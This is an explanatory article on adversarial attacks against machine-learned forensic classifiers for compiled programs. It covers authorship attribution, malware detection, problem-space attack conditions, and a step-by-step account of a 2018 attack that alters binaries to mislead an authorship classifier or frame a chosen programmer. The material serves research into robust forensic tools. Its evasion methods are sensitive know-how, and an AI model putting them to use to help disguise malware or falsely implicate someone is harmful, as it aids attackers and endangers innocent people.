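# Attacking machine-learned forensic tools for program files: what the attacks reveal and how to design better tools

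## How forensic classifiers read a program, and what an attack on one is

A forensic classifier is a machine-learned model that infers a fact about a compiled program from the program file alone, such as who wrote it, which compiler built it, whether part of it matches known code, or whether it is malicious. The file, called a binary, contains machine instructions and data instead of the programmer's source code, and an investigator who finds one on a compromised machine often has nothing else to work from. Researchers have trained forensic classifiers since at least 2010. Some also attack them by altering a program so that it behaves as before but receives a different label, to learn what the label depended on. The changes an attack can make depend on how the program is processed between the programmer's editor and the prediction.

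### From source code to a prediction

*Does Coding Style Really Survive Compilation?*, a 2025 replication study by Ali, Bilgis and colleagues, uses a short C program to show what compilation does. The main function takes a number from the command line and passes it, with the constant 3, to a second function, f. Inside f, a loop counts down from 3 to 1, adding twice the count to the number when the count is even and subtracting 1 when it is odd. At the end, f prints the result. In the source code, the names m and k, the comments, the indentation and the decision to give the loop its own function all show the writer's habits.

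The compiler discards the comments, the layout and the names of local variables. It keeps the names of functions in a symbol table, a list that pairs names with addresses for linkers and debuggers. How much of the program's structure survives depends on the optimisation setting. With optimisation off, the machine code still has two functions, a loop and a test for evenness. With optimisation on, the compiler may copy the body of f into main, write out the three rounds of the loop one after another, work out each test in advance (the count can only be 3, then 2, then 1) and delete the branches that can never run. Three steps of arithmetic remain: subtract 1, add 4, subtract 1. Another programmer who wrote those three steps by hand could get the same instructions.

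Compilation also adds a header, start-up code, tables of offsets from one part of the file to another, and links to library functions such as printf. Common compilers record the name of the source file too. Before release, a developer can strip the binary, which deletes the symbol table but leaves the code unchanged. Stripped files are common in real reverse engineering, according to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (2025). On Linux, the names of functions in shared libraries usually remain after stripping, because the system needs them to load the program.

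The forensic tool starts from this string of bytes. A disassembler translates the bytes into readable instructions, and the tool uses the jumps among them to draw a control-flow graph, a map of each function's blocks of instructions and the routes between them. The graph of f has a loop and a fork in the unoptimised program but is a straight line in the optimised one. Many tools add a decompiler, which reconstructs C-like source code from the instructions, with invented names where the originals are missing.

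Disassembly can introduce errors because no procedure can separate instructions from data correctly in every case. Disassemblers use rules of thumb, and the crudest do not try to separate the two. Ali and colleagues give a second tiny program that stores one long constant. The simple disassembler ndisasm turns the bytes of that constant into five instructions that nobody wrote and the processor never runs.

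The tool then measures properties of what it has extracted, such as how often "call printf" occurs or how often one kind of block leads to another. Each measured property is a feature, and the measurements, listed in a fixed order, form the feature vector. For the loop program, the entry for calls to printf would be 1 and the entry for calls to scanf would be 0. The full vector may have hundreds of thousands of entries. The model receives only these numbers. It computes a score for every label it has learned and predicts the label with the highest score. A habit that no feature measures therefore has no influence on the result, and phantom instructions count as much as real ones. Newer neural models learn their own features from bytes or instructions, but they too receive only what the earlier steps produced.

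### Four tasks, and what an error costs

Authorship identification predicts which of a known set of programmers wrote a program, after training on sample binaries by each of them. Compiler identification recovers the compiler, its version and the optimisation level. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2011 system that reached 99% for the compiler family and 92% for the version. Authorship tools rely on compiler identification because, unless the training samples were built with the same compiler and settings as the unknown file, the model may learn to tell compilers apart instead of people.

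Function similarity is the task of deciding whether two pieces of machine code do the same thing or come from the same source. The model maps each function to a vector, and training moves the vectors of matching functions closer together, even when different compilers produced the functions. Analysts use function similarity to find known library code, or a known vulnerable function, in an unfamiliar file. *AsmRAG* (2026), which describes a malware detector built on this idea, lists SAFE and Asm2Vec among the early models and jTrans among the later ones. Malware detection sorts files into malicious and harmless, and is the only one of the four tasks whose results ordinary computer users see.

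In *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification*, Meng, Miller and Jha (2018) list malware forensics, software supply chain checks and plagiarism cases as uses for authorship identification. Caliskan and colleagues add copyright disputes and suspected breaches of non-compete clauses by employees. They also describe a surveillance agency that wants to unmask whoever wrote a tool for getting around censorship, a case where correct identification causes the harm.

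When a malware detector errs, it either lets an attack through or blocks a legitimate program. When a tool misidentifies the compiler, the error carries over unnoticed into the authorship stage, where the analyst trains on the wrong samples. When a tool misidentifies the author, Ali and colleagues warn, the false match can implicate someone who had nothing to do with the software, especially if the authorities who receive the result do not know how often such results are wrong.

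The usual design makes this worse because it assumes that the true author is on the list of candidates. Caliskan and colleagues trained a classifier on programs by 100 programmers, then gave it 900 programs by other people. It attributed every one of them to one of the 100. Its average confidence was 0.40, not far below the 0.49 it averaged when it misattributed programs by the programmers it knew. An analyst can reject every attribution below a confidence threshold, though this also discards some correct ones. In this experiment, a threshold of about 0.72 made 90% of decisions correct, including refusals.

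### The authorship classifier of 2018

Caliskan and colleagues presented their classifier at the NDSS security symposium in 2018, and later papers often cite it as Caliskan-Islam. Meng and colleagues attacked this classifier, and Ali and colleagues replicated it.

It extracts features in three ways. First, it takes short runs of tokens, some within a single instruction and some spanning two, from the output of two disassemblers. One, ndisasm, decodes the file from the first byte to the last, whether or not the bytes are code. The other, radare2, parses the file format and tries to decode only code. Second, it takes single blocks and pairs of connected blocks from radare2's control-flow graphs. Third, it uses the Hex-Rays decompiler to produce C-like code, which a parser turns into a syntax tree, a diagram of how statements and expressions nest. Words in the decompiled code and nodes in the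 tree become features. On average, 70 lines of source became about 900 lines of decompiled code.

From 900 binaries by 100 programmers this process yielded some 705,000 features, far more than the data could support. A rare instruction that happened to occur in one person's programs would look like a perfect clue. Caliskan and colleagues therefore ranked features by information gain, the amount by which knowing a feature reduces uncertainty about the author:

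gain(f) = H(author) − H(author | f)

H is entropy, measured in bits. With 100 equally likely authors, H(author) is log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, and a feature that split the authors cleanly in half would have a gain of one bit. The first step left fewer than 2,000 features. The second kept the 53 that correlated with authorship but not with one another. Accuracy rose from just above 30% with all the features to 90% after the first step and 96% after the second.

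The final model is a random forest of 500 decision trees. Each tree is grown on a random sample of the training data, with only a few randomly selected features available at each split. Each tree predicts one author. The forest's prediction is the most frequent author, and its confidence is the share of trees that predicted that author.

The data came from Google Code Jam, a programming contest in which everybody solves the same problems. Each round of testing used solutions to a problem absent from the training data, so the classifier could not succeed by recognising the task. Caliskan and colleagues also tried the 53 features on 100 new programmers and again got 96%, so the features were probably not quirks of the first hundred people. This result cannot show that the features measure style, and 35 of the 53 came from ndisasm, the disassembler that decodes data as if it were code.

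### Where authorship accuracy stands

The 96% figure is for 32-bit programs compiled without optimisation and with their symbols intact. Caliskan and colleagues reported 83% for 600 programmers, 89% for 100 programmers at the highest optimisation level, and about 72% for 100 programmers after they removed the symbols. They reported 65% for 50 programmers on code from the public hosting site GitHub. All of these are far above chance, which is 1% for 100 candidates, and well above the 51% that Rosenblum and colleagues reached for 191 programmers in 2011.

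Ali and colleagues reran the method with the published code and got 63% for 100 authors. For 20 authors they averaged 82%, with individual samples of authors ranging from 70% to 89%. When they made a single change, limiting ndisasm to the section of the file that holds real code, the average for 20 authors fell to 68%. With optimisation on as well, it was between 54% and 57%.

| Setting | Candidates | Caliskan and colleagues | Ali and colleagues | Ali and colleagues, ndisasm on code only |
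|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 100 | 96% | 63% | no figure |
| Unoptimised | 20 | 99% | 82% | 68% |
| Highest optimisation level | 100 | 89% | no figure | no figure |
| Highest optimisation level | 20 | no figure | 80% | 54% |
| Stripped, unoptimised | 100 | 72% | no figure | no figure |
| Stripped, unoptimised | 20 | no figure | 58% | no figure |

Differences between the original study and the replication may account for some of the gap between 96% and 63%. The original data set was unavailable for privacy reasons, so the replication used different authors and tasks, from a longer run of contests. The published code also lacked the second selection step, and Ali and colleagues kept 200 features because keeping only 53 gave poor results. Meng and colleagues, who had the original source files, reached 90% for 30 authors on 64-bit programs. The drop from 82% to 68% is harder to attribute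 to differences in setup, because everything else in that comparison stayed the same.

Other recent studies had similar results. Alrabaee, Al-kfairy and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Binary Code Authorship Analysis*, tested several methods and found that accuracy varied with the data set and that some of the selected features seemed unrelated to style. For source code, where the task is easier, *Source Code Authorship Attribution Does Not Generalize from Competitions to Classrooms* (2026) reports high accuracy for up to 1,000 contest authors, but not on coursework. By contrast, Abuhamad and colleagues claimed very high accuracy for a neural network that works on decompiled code, even after optimisation and stripping. Ali and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that some of the clues there came from error messages and other stored text.

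Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2024) built OCEAN, which takes two compiled functions by unknown authors and scores how likely it is that one person wrote both, instead of choosing among named people. On real projects absent from its training, it achieved an area under the ROC curve of 0.86, meaning that a random same-author pair outscores a random different-author pair 86% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This figure cannot be compared with an accuracy among 100 named people, but the test is closer to what an investigator faces.

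Binaries seem to carry some trace of who wrote them. For optimised contest programs, when ndisasm disassembles only real code, this method picks the right person out of 20 a little more than half the time. That might help an investigator shorten a list of suspects, but it is far from enough to accuse anyone.

### What counts as an attack

All these figures are for programmers who were not trying to mislead the classifier. Caliskan and colleagues also tested programs that an automatic tool had obfuscated, or scrambled, and still reached 88% accuracy. But the tool was not designed to mislead the classifier, and they trained the classifier on programs scrambled in the same way.

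In a test-time attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained classifier so that it predicts wrongly. Planting bad examples in the training data is a different attack, known as poisoning. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, which is enough for an author who wants to stay hidden. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives one chosen wrong answer, such as the name of a programmer the attacker wants to frame. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed. Meng and colleagues reported success rates of 96% for untargeted attacks and 46% for targeted ones.

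An attack's success rate means little unless we know what the attacker knew. An attacker with full knowledge has the model, its list of features and its extraction tools, and can work out in private how any change would affect the prediction. A query-only attacker can submit files and observe the answers, but has to infer the rest. An attacker with no access builds a substitute model, attacks that, and relies on transfer, the tendency of an input made to fool one model to fool another. Meng and colleagues assumed full knowledge, which is the usual choice for a worst-case test. Withstanding such an attack is some reason to trust a classifier, though one that fails may still be safe from an outsider who can neither see it nor query it.

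### Why a binary is harder to alter than an image

Much of the theory of such attacks comes from image recognition. The attacker's job there is simple in one respect, because the model receives the same grid of numbers that makes up the image, and an image with any pixel slightly changed is still an image.

A forensic classifier uses a function φ to turn a program file b into a vector of numerical features, which a model m then classifies, so the prediction is m(φ(b)). The possible vectors φ(b) make up the feature space, and the real files make up the problem space. An attack in feature space only has to find a vector x′ that m misclassifies, while an attack in problem space has to produce a file b′ that runs, does what b did, and has a feature vector φ(b′) that m misclassifies. There is no general way to invert φ to get b′ from x′.

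An attack that changes feature values directly often produces a vector that no program could have. Suppose one feature counts the instruction "push rax", another counts "push rbx", and a third counts the two in succession. No file can contain the pair four times and "push rax" only twice, but an algorithm that adjusts each number separately may well propose that. It may also propose that an instruction occur 2.7 times. Such a vector can reduce the model's measured accuracy to zero, but nobody can use it in a real attack.

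The file is also easy to break. On Intel processors, the hexadecimal byte 74 can encode "jump if equal" and 75 "jump if not equal". They differ by one bit, and flipping it in the loop program's test for evenness would swap the test's two branches, making the program print a different number. Other single-bit changes stop the file from loading or make the program crash partway through. Inserting bytes is no safer, because parts of a binary refer to one another by offset. If the insertion shifts those parts, the references point to the wrong place unless the attacker repairs them.

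Features also differ in how hard they are to change. An instruction is local, so an attacker can often swap it for an equivalent one. The shape of the control-flow graph depends on many instructions at once, and changing it without changing what the program does takes far more work. How hard a classifier is to attack therefore depends heavily on which of these features it gives the most weight, and its accuracy on unaltered programs does not measure this difficulty.

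## What an attack shows that a test set cannot

To measure a classifier's accuracy, researchers hold back some labelled programs from training and count how many the finished model gets right. This count reliably predicts how the model will do in use only if the programs that arrive later resemble the ones held back. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, call this the stationarity assumption. Cross-validation cannot check it, because it repeatedly splits a single collection of data into training and test portions.

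For a forensic tool, the assumption is weakest in the cases that matter most. Contestants in Google Code Jam had no reason to disguise their code, but people who write malware do, and so does anyone who wants a rival to take the blame. Because these people also control what is in the file that the investigator finds, the tool's average performance on undisguised files is a poor guide to its performance on theirs. It is more important to know whether they can make a file that fools the tool and how much effort that takes, which we can find out by attacking the tool ourselves.

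### From Kerckhoffs to simulated attacks

Cryptographers have reasoned like this since the 19th century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a military communication system should remain secure even if the enemy knows its whole design. Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, quotes the mathematician Claude Shannon's shorter version, "the enemy knows the system". *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) explains that designers who rely mainly on secrecy take a risk and may feel safe when they are not. Kerckhoffs's principle does not, however, oblige anyone to publish every detail.

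Kerckhoffs's principle does not carry over to classifiers unchanged, because they have no real equivalent of a cipher's key, a short secret that the principle lets users keep and that they can replace if it leaks. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) cites Kerckhoffs when it assumes that the attacker knows everything, down to the model's trained weights. This is harsher than the cryptographic rule because it leaves the defender no secret at all.

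Biggio and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for testing classifiers. They contrast it with the usual reactive arms race, in which designers respond to attacks already in circulation. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) illustrates this arms race with spam. In 2005 spammers began to put their message inside an attached image, which text filters could not read. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with software that extracts text from pictures. Spammers then covered the images with random noise, and researchers trained new filters on visual properties.

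A proactive designer goes through the same cycle in private, before release. They describe the attacker's goal, knowledge and power to change the data, simulate the attack, measure the damage, repair what seems worth repairing, and start again. Biggio and colleagues expect this to slow each round of the race, because the attacker needs more time and skill to find the next weakness, but they do not claim that it ends the race.

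Not everyone accepts that proactive security is better. In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) proved in a game-theoretic model that a reactive defender can compete with the best fixed proactive defence, provided the defender learns from all past attacks and does not overreact to the latest one. The reactive defender also copes better with not knowing what the attacker wants. But learning from past attacks requires noticing them. People notice spam when it reaches their inbox, whereas an investigator who receives the wrong programmer's name may never find out. This seems to be the best reason to simulate attacks on forensic tools in advance.

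### Accuracy under attack

Ordinary accuracy and an attack's success rate combine into one figure. Suppose researchers attack only the files that the classifier already labels correctly, as Meng and colleagues did, and leave its existing mistakes alone. A file then ends up with the right label only if the classifier was right to begin with and the attack failed:

accuracy under attack = ordinary accuracy × (1 − untargeted success rate)

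For 30 authors, Meng and colleagues report 89% accuracy without an attack and a 98% success rate for untargeted attacks. Accuracy under attack is therefore just under 2% (0.89 × 0.02), below the 3% expected from random guessing.

The formula fails if researchers attack every test file and count every wrong label afterwards as a success. Their success rate already includes the classifier's ordinary mistakes, so multiplying by ordinary accuracy would count those mistakes twice. The formula also fails for a targeted success rate, because an attempt to make the classifier name Bob may count as a failure when the classifier wrongly names Carol instead.

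The 2% describes a world where every file is hostile. If only a share p of files is hostile, and the attacks are no more common among hard files than easy ones, overall accuracy is

ordinary accuracy × (1 − p × untargeted success rate)

If one file in a hundred is hostile, a tool that is 90% accurate on ordinary files but wrong on every hostile one still has an overall accuracy of 89.1%. Its complete failure on hostile files lowers the average by less than a point. A larger test set would not help much, even if it included a few hostile files.

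A single success rate also describes only one strength of attack. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength, such as the amount of change the attacker may make. In their plot of two hypothetical classifiers, the one that is more accurate on unaltered data loses accuracy faster and soon falls below the other. A buyer who looked only at test accuracy would choose the one that is easier to fool.

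### What success and failure prove

A successful attack produces a program file that still does its job but now gets the wrong label. The researcher knows exactly where this file differs from the original, so those differences must have changed the label. An ordinary test error is much harder to interpret. When a classifier confuses two programmers, their programs may differ in thousands of ways, any of which could have caused the error.

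A fault is more serious the less an attacker needs to exploit it. If someone who has never seen the model can change its prediction by blindly adding a few instructions, almost anyone could, and an innocent change to the program might have the same effect. Meng and colleagues' attacker was fully informed, so its success rate is less alarming than the same rate would be for a blind attacker.

The failure of a blind attacker is weak evidence of robustness, because a better-informed attacker may still succeed. The failure of a fully informed attacker is the best evidence of robustness that an experiment can give. This is the argument for Meng and colleagues' choice of a fully informed attacker, since if their attack had mostly failed, weaker attackers using similar methods would have had little hope. A researcher who wants to show that a fault is easy to exploit should instead choose the weakest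 attacker who can still exploit it.

An attacker's strength depends on method as well as knowledge. Many attacks follow the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input moves the model's score fastest. Some defences make the gradient useless without removing the inputs that fool the model, so an attacker who relies on the gradient fails even with full knowledge of the system. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and got past seven of them with attacks that worked around the useless gradients. Roh, Jeon and colleagues (2025) similarly found that two detectors of phishing websites, PhishIntention and Dynaphish, were much less robust than the original studies had reported. A failed attack is evidence about the methods tried, so a report of robustness needs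 to describe them.

Biggio and Roli point out that even an attacker who can only submit files and read the answers knows what the classifier is for, and must have some idea which changes could affect it. For example, adding code that never runs will have no effect on a malware detector that works by running the program and watching what it does. In studies, an attacker with "zero knowledge" is usually assumed to know the general type of feature the model uses, but nothing else about the model.

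### What makes an attack valid

None of this reasoning holds if the altered file is not a working program. Pierazzi and colleagues define a valid attack as a search. The attacker looks for a sequence of changes T that turns the file b into T(b), such that the model gives the wanted label t to the features of T(b). To measure progress, they subtract the score of the wanted label from the highest score of any other:

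f_t(x) = (highest score among the other labels) − (score of t)

If 40% of the trees in a random forest vote for Ann and 25% for Bob, the value for Bob is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15. The attack succeeds when this value drops below zero. The same is true of an ordinary feature-space attack, but in a problem-space attack T(b) must also meet four conditions.

The attacker must be able to make the changes automatically, using a fixed set of transformations. Some attackers can only add content, while others can also remove or replace it. This difference matters when interpreting a result, because an attack that can only add content will fail against some classifiers that a less restricted attack would defeat.

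The changes must also preserve the program's behaviour. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so Pierazzi and colleagues require both versions to pass every test in a set. A broken program can still pass if no test covers the broken part. Pierazzi and colleagues think an earlier Android attack by Yang and colleagues may have altered behaviour considerably, which would explain why so many of the modified apps failed.

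For a malware detector, preserved behaviour also determines the correct answer, since a program that does the same harm is still malicious. It doesn't determine the correct answer for an authorship classifier, because different people who solve the same Code Jam problem write programs that behave much the same. To count as fooling an authorship classifier, an attack should therefore also leave most of the original author's code in place. If an attack rewrote the whole program, it would be unclear whose style the new version should show, even if the behaviour were unchanged.

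The third condition is plausibility, which means that the file should look ordinary to a human analyst who inspects it. Researchers can rarely check this automatically, and some have asked experts to judge the altered programs.

Finally, the change must survive preprocessing, meaning whatever the tool does to a file before the model receives it. Adding a permission that an Android app never uses preserves the app's behaviour, but a simple check for unused permissions can remove it. Pierazzi and colleagues similarly fault an attack by Rosenberg and colleagues because it left traces that a tool could detect without machine learning, and because it relied on calls that do nothing, which an analyst could find by running the program. An attack that fails this condition can still help a designer find a bad feature and an easy repair. In one case, an attack on a detector of malicious PDF files led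 Xu and colleagues to discover that the detector relied heavily on the presence of font objects, which have nothing to do with malice.

### Side effects

These conditions make it hard to hit a chosen feature vector exactly. Suppose the attacker wants one more occurrence of "call printf". The new call needs arguments, the instructions that load them are features too, and their counts rise as well. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unplanned changes side-effect features and write the result as

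φ(T(b)) = x + δ + η

where x is the original vector, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effect. The side effect can help the attack or spoil it, and the attacker usually cannot calculate it in advance. In Meng and colleagues' experiments between 0 and 20 features changed by accident. Most of them were ndisasm features, which changed because new sections require changes to the file's header. None of these accidents affected a prediction.

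Pierazzi and colleagues prove that no real file can fool a model unless some feature vector that obeys the constraints on all real files also fools it. But such a vector guarantees a real attack only if the attacker can set features to any permitted value without side effects, which is roughly true of pixels but not of programs. A study that changes only feature values can therefore help to show that a classifier is safe, if its search was thorough, but it cannot show on its own that anyone could build a file that fools the classifier.

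An attack can meet all four conditions. Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a detector that checks Android apps for components such as permissions and web addresses. They took working code from harmless apps and added it, along with whatever it needed to fit, to malicious apps. On a collection of 170,000 apps, they evaded both DREBIN and a hardened version that spreads its weight over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them. Modifying a typical app took a few minutes. The attacker had full knowledge of the model, so the experiment shows that many valid files exist, but not that an outsider would find them as quickly.

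This study is hard to compare with others. *Adversarial Binaries*, a January 2025 review in ACM Computing Surveys of attacks on malware detectors, reports that altered programs have deceived many kinds of classifier, but that researchers have not agreed on the best way to choose or make the alterations. The review finds direct comparison difficult because studies differ in their data, the classifiers they attack and how they check that the altered program still works. The functionality checks are especially suspect, because a study that never runs its altered files may count broken ones as successes. A higher success rate can therefore simply mean a laxer check.

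### Whether real attackers work this way

The main objection to this research is that criminals do not carry out such attacks. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence that any real incident involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector uses deep learning to recognise phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that had been known for decades.

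Apruzzese and colleagues also describe Facebook's layered system for detecting spam. The first layers block attacks that depend on volume, including those that send many queries to learn from the answers. Every layer combines learned models with other techniques, and the verdict comes after a delay. A spammer has to get past all the layers, so a method that fools one model in a laboratory may still fail against the whole system.

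Apruzzese and colleagues' third case is a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The winners needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. If the winners spent extra days keeping their count low, then counting queries, as most research does, misses much of the effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues also examined 88 papers on attacks and defences that four leading security conferences accepted between 2019 and 2021. They found three that gave a cost in dollars and none that counted human effort.

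*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about how much access outsiders have to their systems. Only 4.1% described a system where a third party could both obtain the model and submit inputs, which a fully informed attack requires. A larger share, 34.6%, described one where a third party could submit inputs, whether or not they could obtain the model. Query limits tended towards extremes, with 36.5% allowing no queries, about 16% allowing fewer than 100, and about 16% allowing an unlimited number. Only 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, a range in which many published attacks operate.

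These figures weaken the case for assuming full knowledge, but Grosse and colleagues also conclude that all six types of attack they studied remain possible in practice. Their respondents came from many industries, and 13.7% worked in cybersecurity. The survey asked about the access that companies grant, so it doesn't cover stolen or reconstructed models. A more recent version of the objection concerns systems that monitor network traffic for intrusions. According to *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), simple blind changes are a more practical threat to such a system than calculated ones, because real attackers cannot see its gradients, outsiders are not meant to query it, and its features constrain one another so tightly that many calculated changes are infeasible.

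Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue from cost. A robust model, one that attackers cannot easily fool, is usually less accurate on ordinary inputs and can take 100 to over 1,000 times as much computation to train. They compare a normal model that loses to every attack with a robust model that resists every attack. Let A be the normal model's accuracy, p the share of inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that robustness costs. If all errors are equally expensive and training is free, the two models break even when

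z = A × p

If the original model is 95% accurate and 1% of files are attacks, a robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth having. That allows a loss of 0.95 percentage points, and many robust models lose far more.

The assumption that all errors cost the same does most of the work. Raff and colleagues themselves note that an error somebody engineered may cost orders of magnitude more than an accidental one. If c is the ratio between the two costs, the same comparison gives

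z = A × cp / (1 − p + cp)

At a ratio of 100, with the other numbers unchanged, the robust model could lose about 48 percentage points and still break even. A shop that recommends products and a laboratory whose report may lead to an arrest can agree on p and still reach opposite conclusions.

Raff and colleagues also reviewed eight well-known attacks on real systems and found that better security around the model would usually have been enough. In China, thieves used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face check at a government tax office and took $77 million. Raff and colleagues propose requiring stronger proof of identity, such as a fingerprint or a cryptographic key. In another case, somebody built a copy of Proofpoint's spam filter and used it to find messages that the original would let through, but other parts of Proofpoint's system were unaffected.

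The exception among the eight is Cylance, an antivirus product and the case closest to binary forensics. It combined a learned detector with a list of known good software to avoid false alarms. People who reverse-engineered the product found the list, and malicious files containing strings from it then passed as harmless. Raff and colleagues consider a robust model one of the only workable remedies in this case, because an antivirus company has to put its detector on its customers' computers, where anyone can study it. They add that packing is normally an easier option for malware authors. It compresses or scrambles a program's contents until the program runs, which hides malware from detectors without any study of the model.

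### How far a diagnosis goes

A tool can have a fault even if no one ever attacks it. Gradients are one way to search for an altered file that exposes the fault. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without gradients could try changes at random and keep the best, though this is an assumption. However the altered file is found, if it still works and receives the wrong label, the classifier was already relying on something it should not have. Raff and colleagues accept this much. They call what models learn, and why, a fundamental scientific question that would justify the research even if no real attack ever occurred, but they deny that the research is a good route to safer products.

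The diagnosis requires a real file, but the conclusion holds even if the researcher had access to the model's weights and no criminal ever will.

A valid attack shows that changing certain features was enough to change the label, but not how much the fault matters on unaltered files. The classifier may still get most ordinary programs right for good reasons, and the attack may have found an unusual way to fool it. To learn whether the classifier's accuracy depends on the bad features, someone has to remove them and measure it again, as Ali and colleagues did when they limited ndisasm to real code.

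The realism objection also applies less to forensic work than to most of the businesses in these surveys. Caliskan and colleagues published the code of their authorship classifier, so an attacker could know the exact method, even without knowing the training data. Packing is an easier way to hide, but an analyst can often see that a file is packed and discount whatever name the tool produces. Someone who wants the tool to name a particular rival has to attack the classifier itself, because packing doesn't help with that.

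The diagnosis gives no estimate of the share of hostile files (p) or of the harm a mistake would cause, and some decisions depend on both. A designer who learns that a feature measures the file's header instead of anyone's style has reason enough to drop it, without estimating how many criminals might exploit it. Retraining the whole model for robustness makes it somewhat less accurate on ordinary files, so that decision does need both estimates, and a high attack success rate in a laboratory is not enough to justify it.

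## The 2018 attack on a binary authorship classifier, step by step

Meng, Miller and Jha started with a program that the classifier attributed correctly and tried to produce a second program that did the same job but that the classifier attributed to somebody else. The attack had to produce an actual program file, not just a set of misleading feature values. As far as they knew, nobody had done this to a binary authorship classifier before. They took their method of searching for misleading feature values from attacks on image recognition. Most of what they added was needed because many combinations of feature values don't match any real program.

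### The classifier and its substitute

The programs came from the Google Code Jam collection that Caliskan and colleagues had used, which covers about 1,000 programmers. For each experiment, Meng and colleagues picked 5, 15, 30, 50 or 100 of these programmers at random and compiled their programs for 64-bit machines using the GCC 5.4.0 compiler with optimisation off. Each programmer had about eight binaries, roughly seven for training and one for testing, so a classifier for 30 programmers had about 30 test programs. Meng and colleagues repeated each experiment five times and averaged the results.

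The target was a random forest trained with Caliskan and colleagues' method. An attacker has no gradient to follow towards a wrong answer, because each tree in the forest compares feature counts with fixed thresholds. Raising a count from 3 to 4 either crosses a threshold, which may change a tree's vote, or has no effect.

Meng and colleagues therefore trained a second classifier on the same data, a neural network with seven hidden layers of 50 units, whose scores change smoothly with its input. They searched for vectors that fooled the network and then tried them on the forest, relying on the attack to transfer between the models. The network was less accurate than the forest in every setting except the smallest. With 15 authors, its accuracy was 80%, compared with 100% for the forest. With 100 authors, it was 68%, compared with 82%.

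This gap had no obvious effect on the attack's success, probably because Meng and colleagues used the network only to find candidate vectors. Whenever a vector fooled the network but not the forest, they generated another, and on average they needed fewer than 200. They could test vectors directly because they had the forest itself. An outsider who could only submit files would have had to build a new file for every try.

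### Features that have to change together

Before the search begins, Meng and colleagues work out which features depend on one another. Some features contain others. In the earlier example of "push rax" followed by "push rbx", neither instruction can be rarer than the pair:

freq(pair) ≤ freq(push rax) and freq(pair) ≤ freq(push rbx)

In other cases, several tools measure the same thing. A call to fprintf, a library function that writes text, appears as one feature from ndisasm, another from radare2 and a third from the decompiled code, and the three counts should agree.

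Writing every such rule by hand is tedious for a large set of features, so Meng and colleagues instead looked at how the counts vary across the training programs. For each pair of features, they computed a correlation coefficient, which equals 1 when the two counts lie exactly on a rising straight line, and linked the features if the coefficient exceeded a threshold such as 0.9. All features connected by a chain of links form one group, so two features can be in the same group without being closely correlated with each other.

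Within a group, the attack assumes that the counts follow straight lines, such as

freq(push rax) = A × freq(pair) + B

Suppose that in the training programs the count of "push rax" is usually twice the count of the pair, plus 1, and the count of "push rbx" is usually the count of the pair, plus 2. A program with 3 pairs would then have 7 "push rax" instructions and 5 "push rbx" instructions. If the count of the pair rises to 4 and the other counts keep to this pattern, "push rax" rises to 9 and "push rbx" to 6, and a real program could have this combination of counts.

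Meng and colleagues make correlated features change together by rescaling every feature to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies, of 1. Perfectly correlated features then always have the same value, so a single number can replace the whole group during the search.

The straight line excludes some counts that the real rule allows. For example, a program can contain 3 pairs and 20 occurrences of "push rax", but the search will never consider that combination. Meng and colleagues accept this because a line fitted to real programs usually gives counts that a program could have. The method also misses nonlinear relationships between features, which they later blame for some of the failures.

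### Searching for a vector that fools the model

Meng and colleagues got their best results with a method that Carlini and Wagner had published in 2017 for images. Meng (2018), in *Fine-Grained Binary Code Authorship Analysis*, a doctoral dissertation that includes the same attack, sets out the mathematics. The network computes a raw score z for every author and predicts the author with the highest. If x is the original vector and δ is the change, the method looks for the δ that minimises

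size(δ) + c × g(x + δ)

The first term keeps the change small. The second is a penalty that falls to zero once the network's prediction is wrong, and the constant c sets how heavily the penalty counts. In an untargeted attack, the penalty is

g = max(score of the true author − best score among the others + s, 0)

where s is a margin of safety. Suppose Ann wrote the program, the network gives her a score of 6, Bob 4 and Carol 1, and the margin is 1. The penalty is then 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. It reaches zero as soon as anyone else's score is at least 1 higher than Ann's.

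A targeted attack uses a different penalty:

g = max(best score among the others − score of the target + s, 0)

If Carol is the target, the penalty starts at 6 − 1 + 1 = 6. Her score has to exceed both Ann's and Bob's, and in a classifier for 100 authors the target's score has to exceed 99 others.

Meng and colleagues measure the size of a change by counting the features that change, whatever the amount, because every changed feature means another edit to the file. An attacker who wants to alter a photograph invisibly may instead prefer to change many pixels slightly. The feature count goes up in whole steps, so it has no slope either. Carlini and Wagner's algorithm therefore solves a smooth version of the problem several times, and after each round it rules out changes to some of the features that contributed least.

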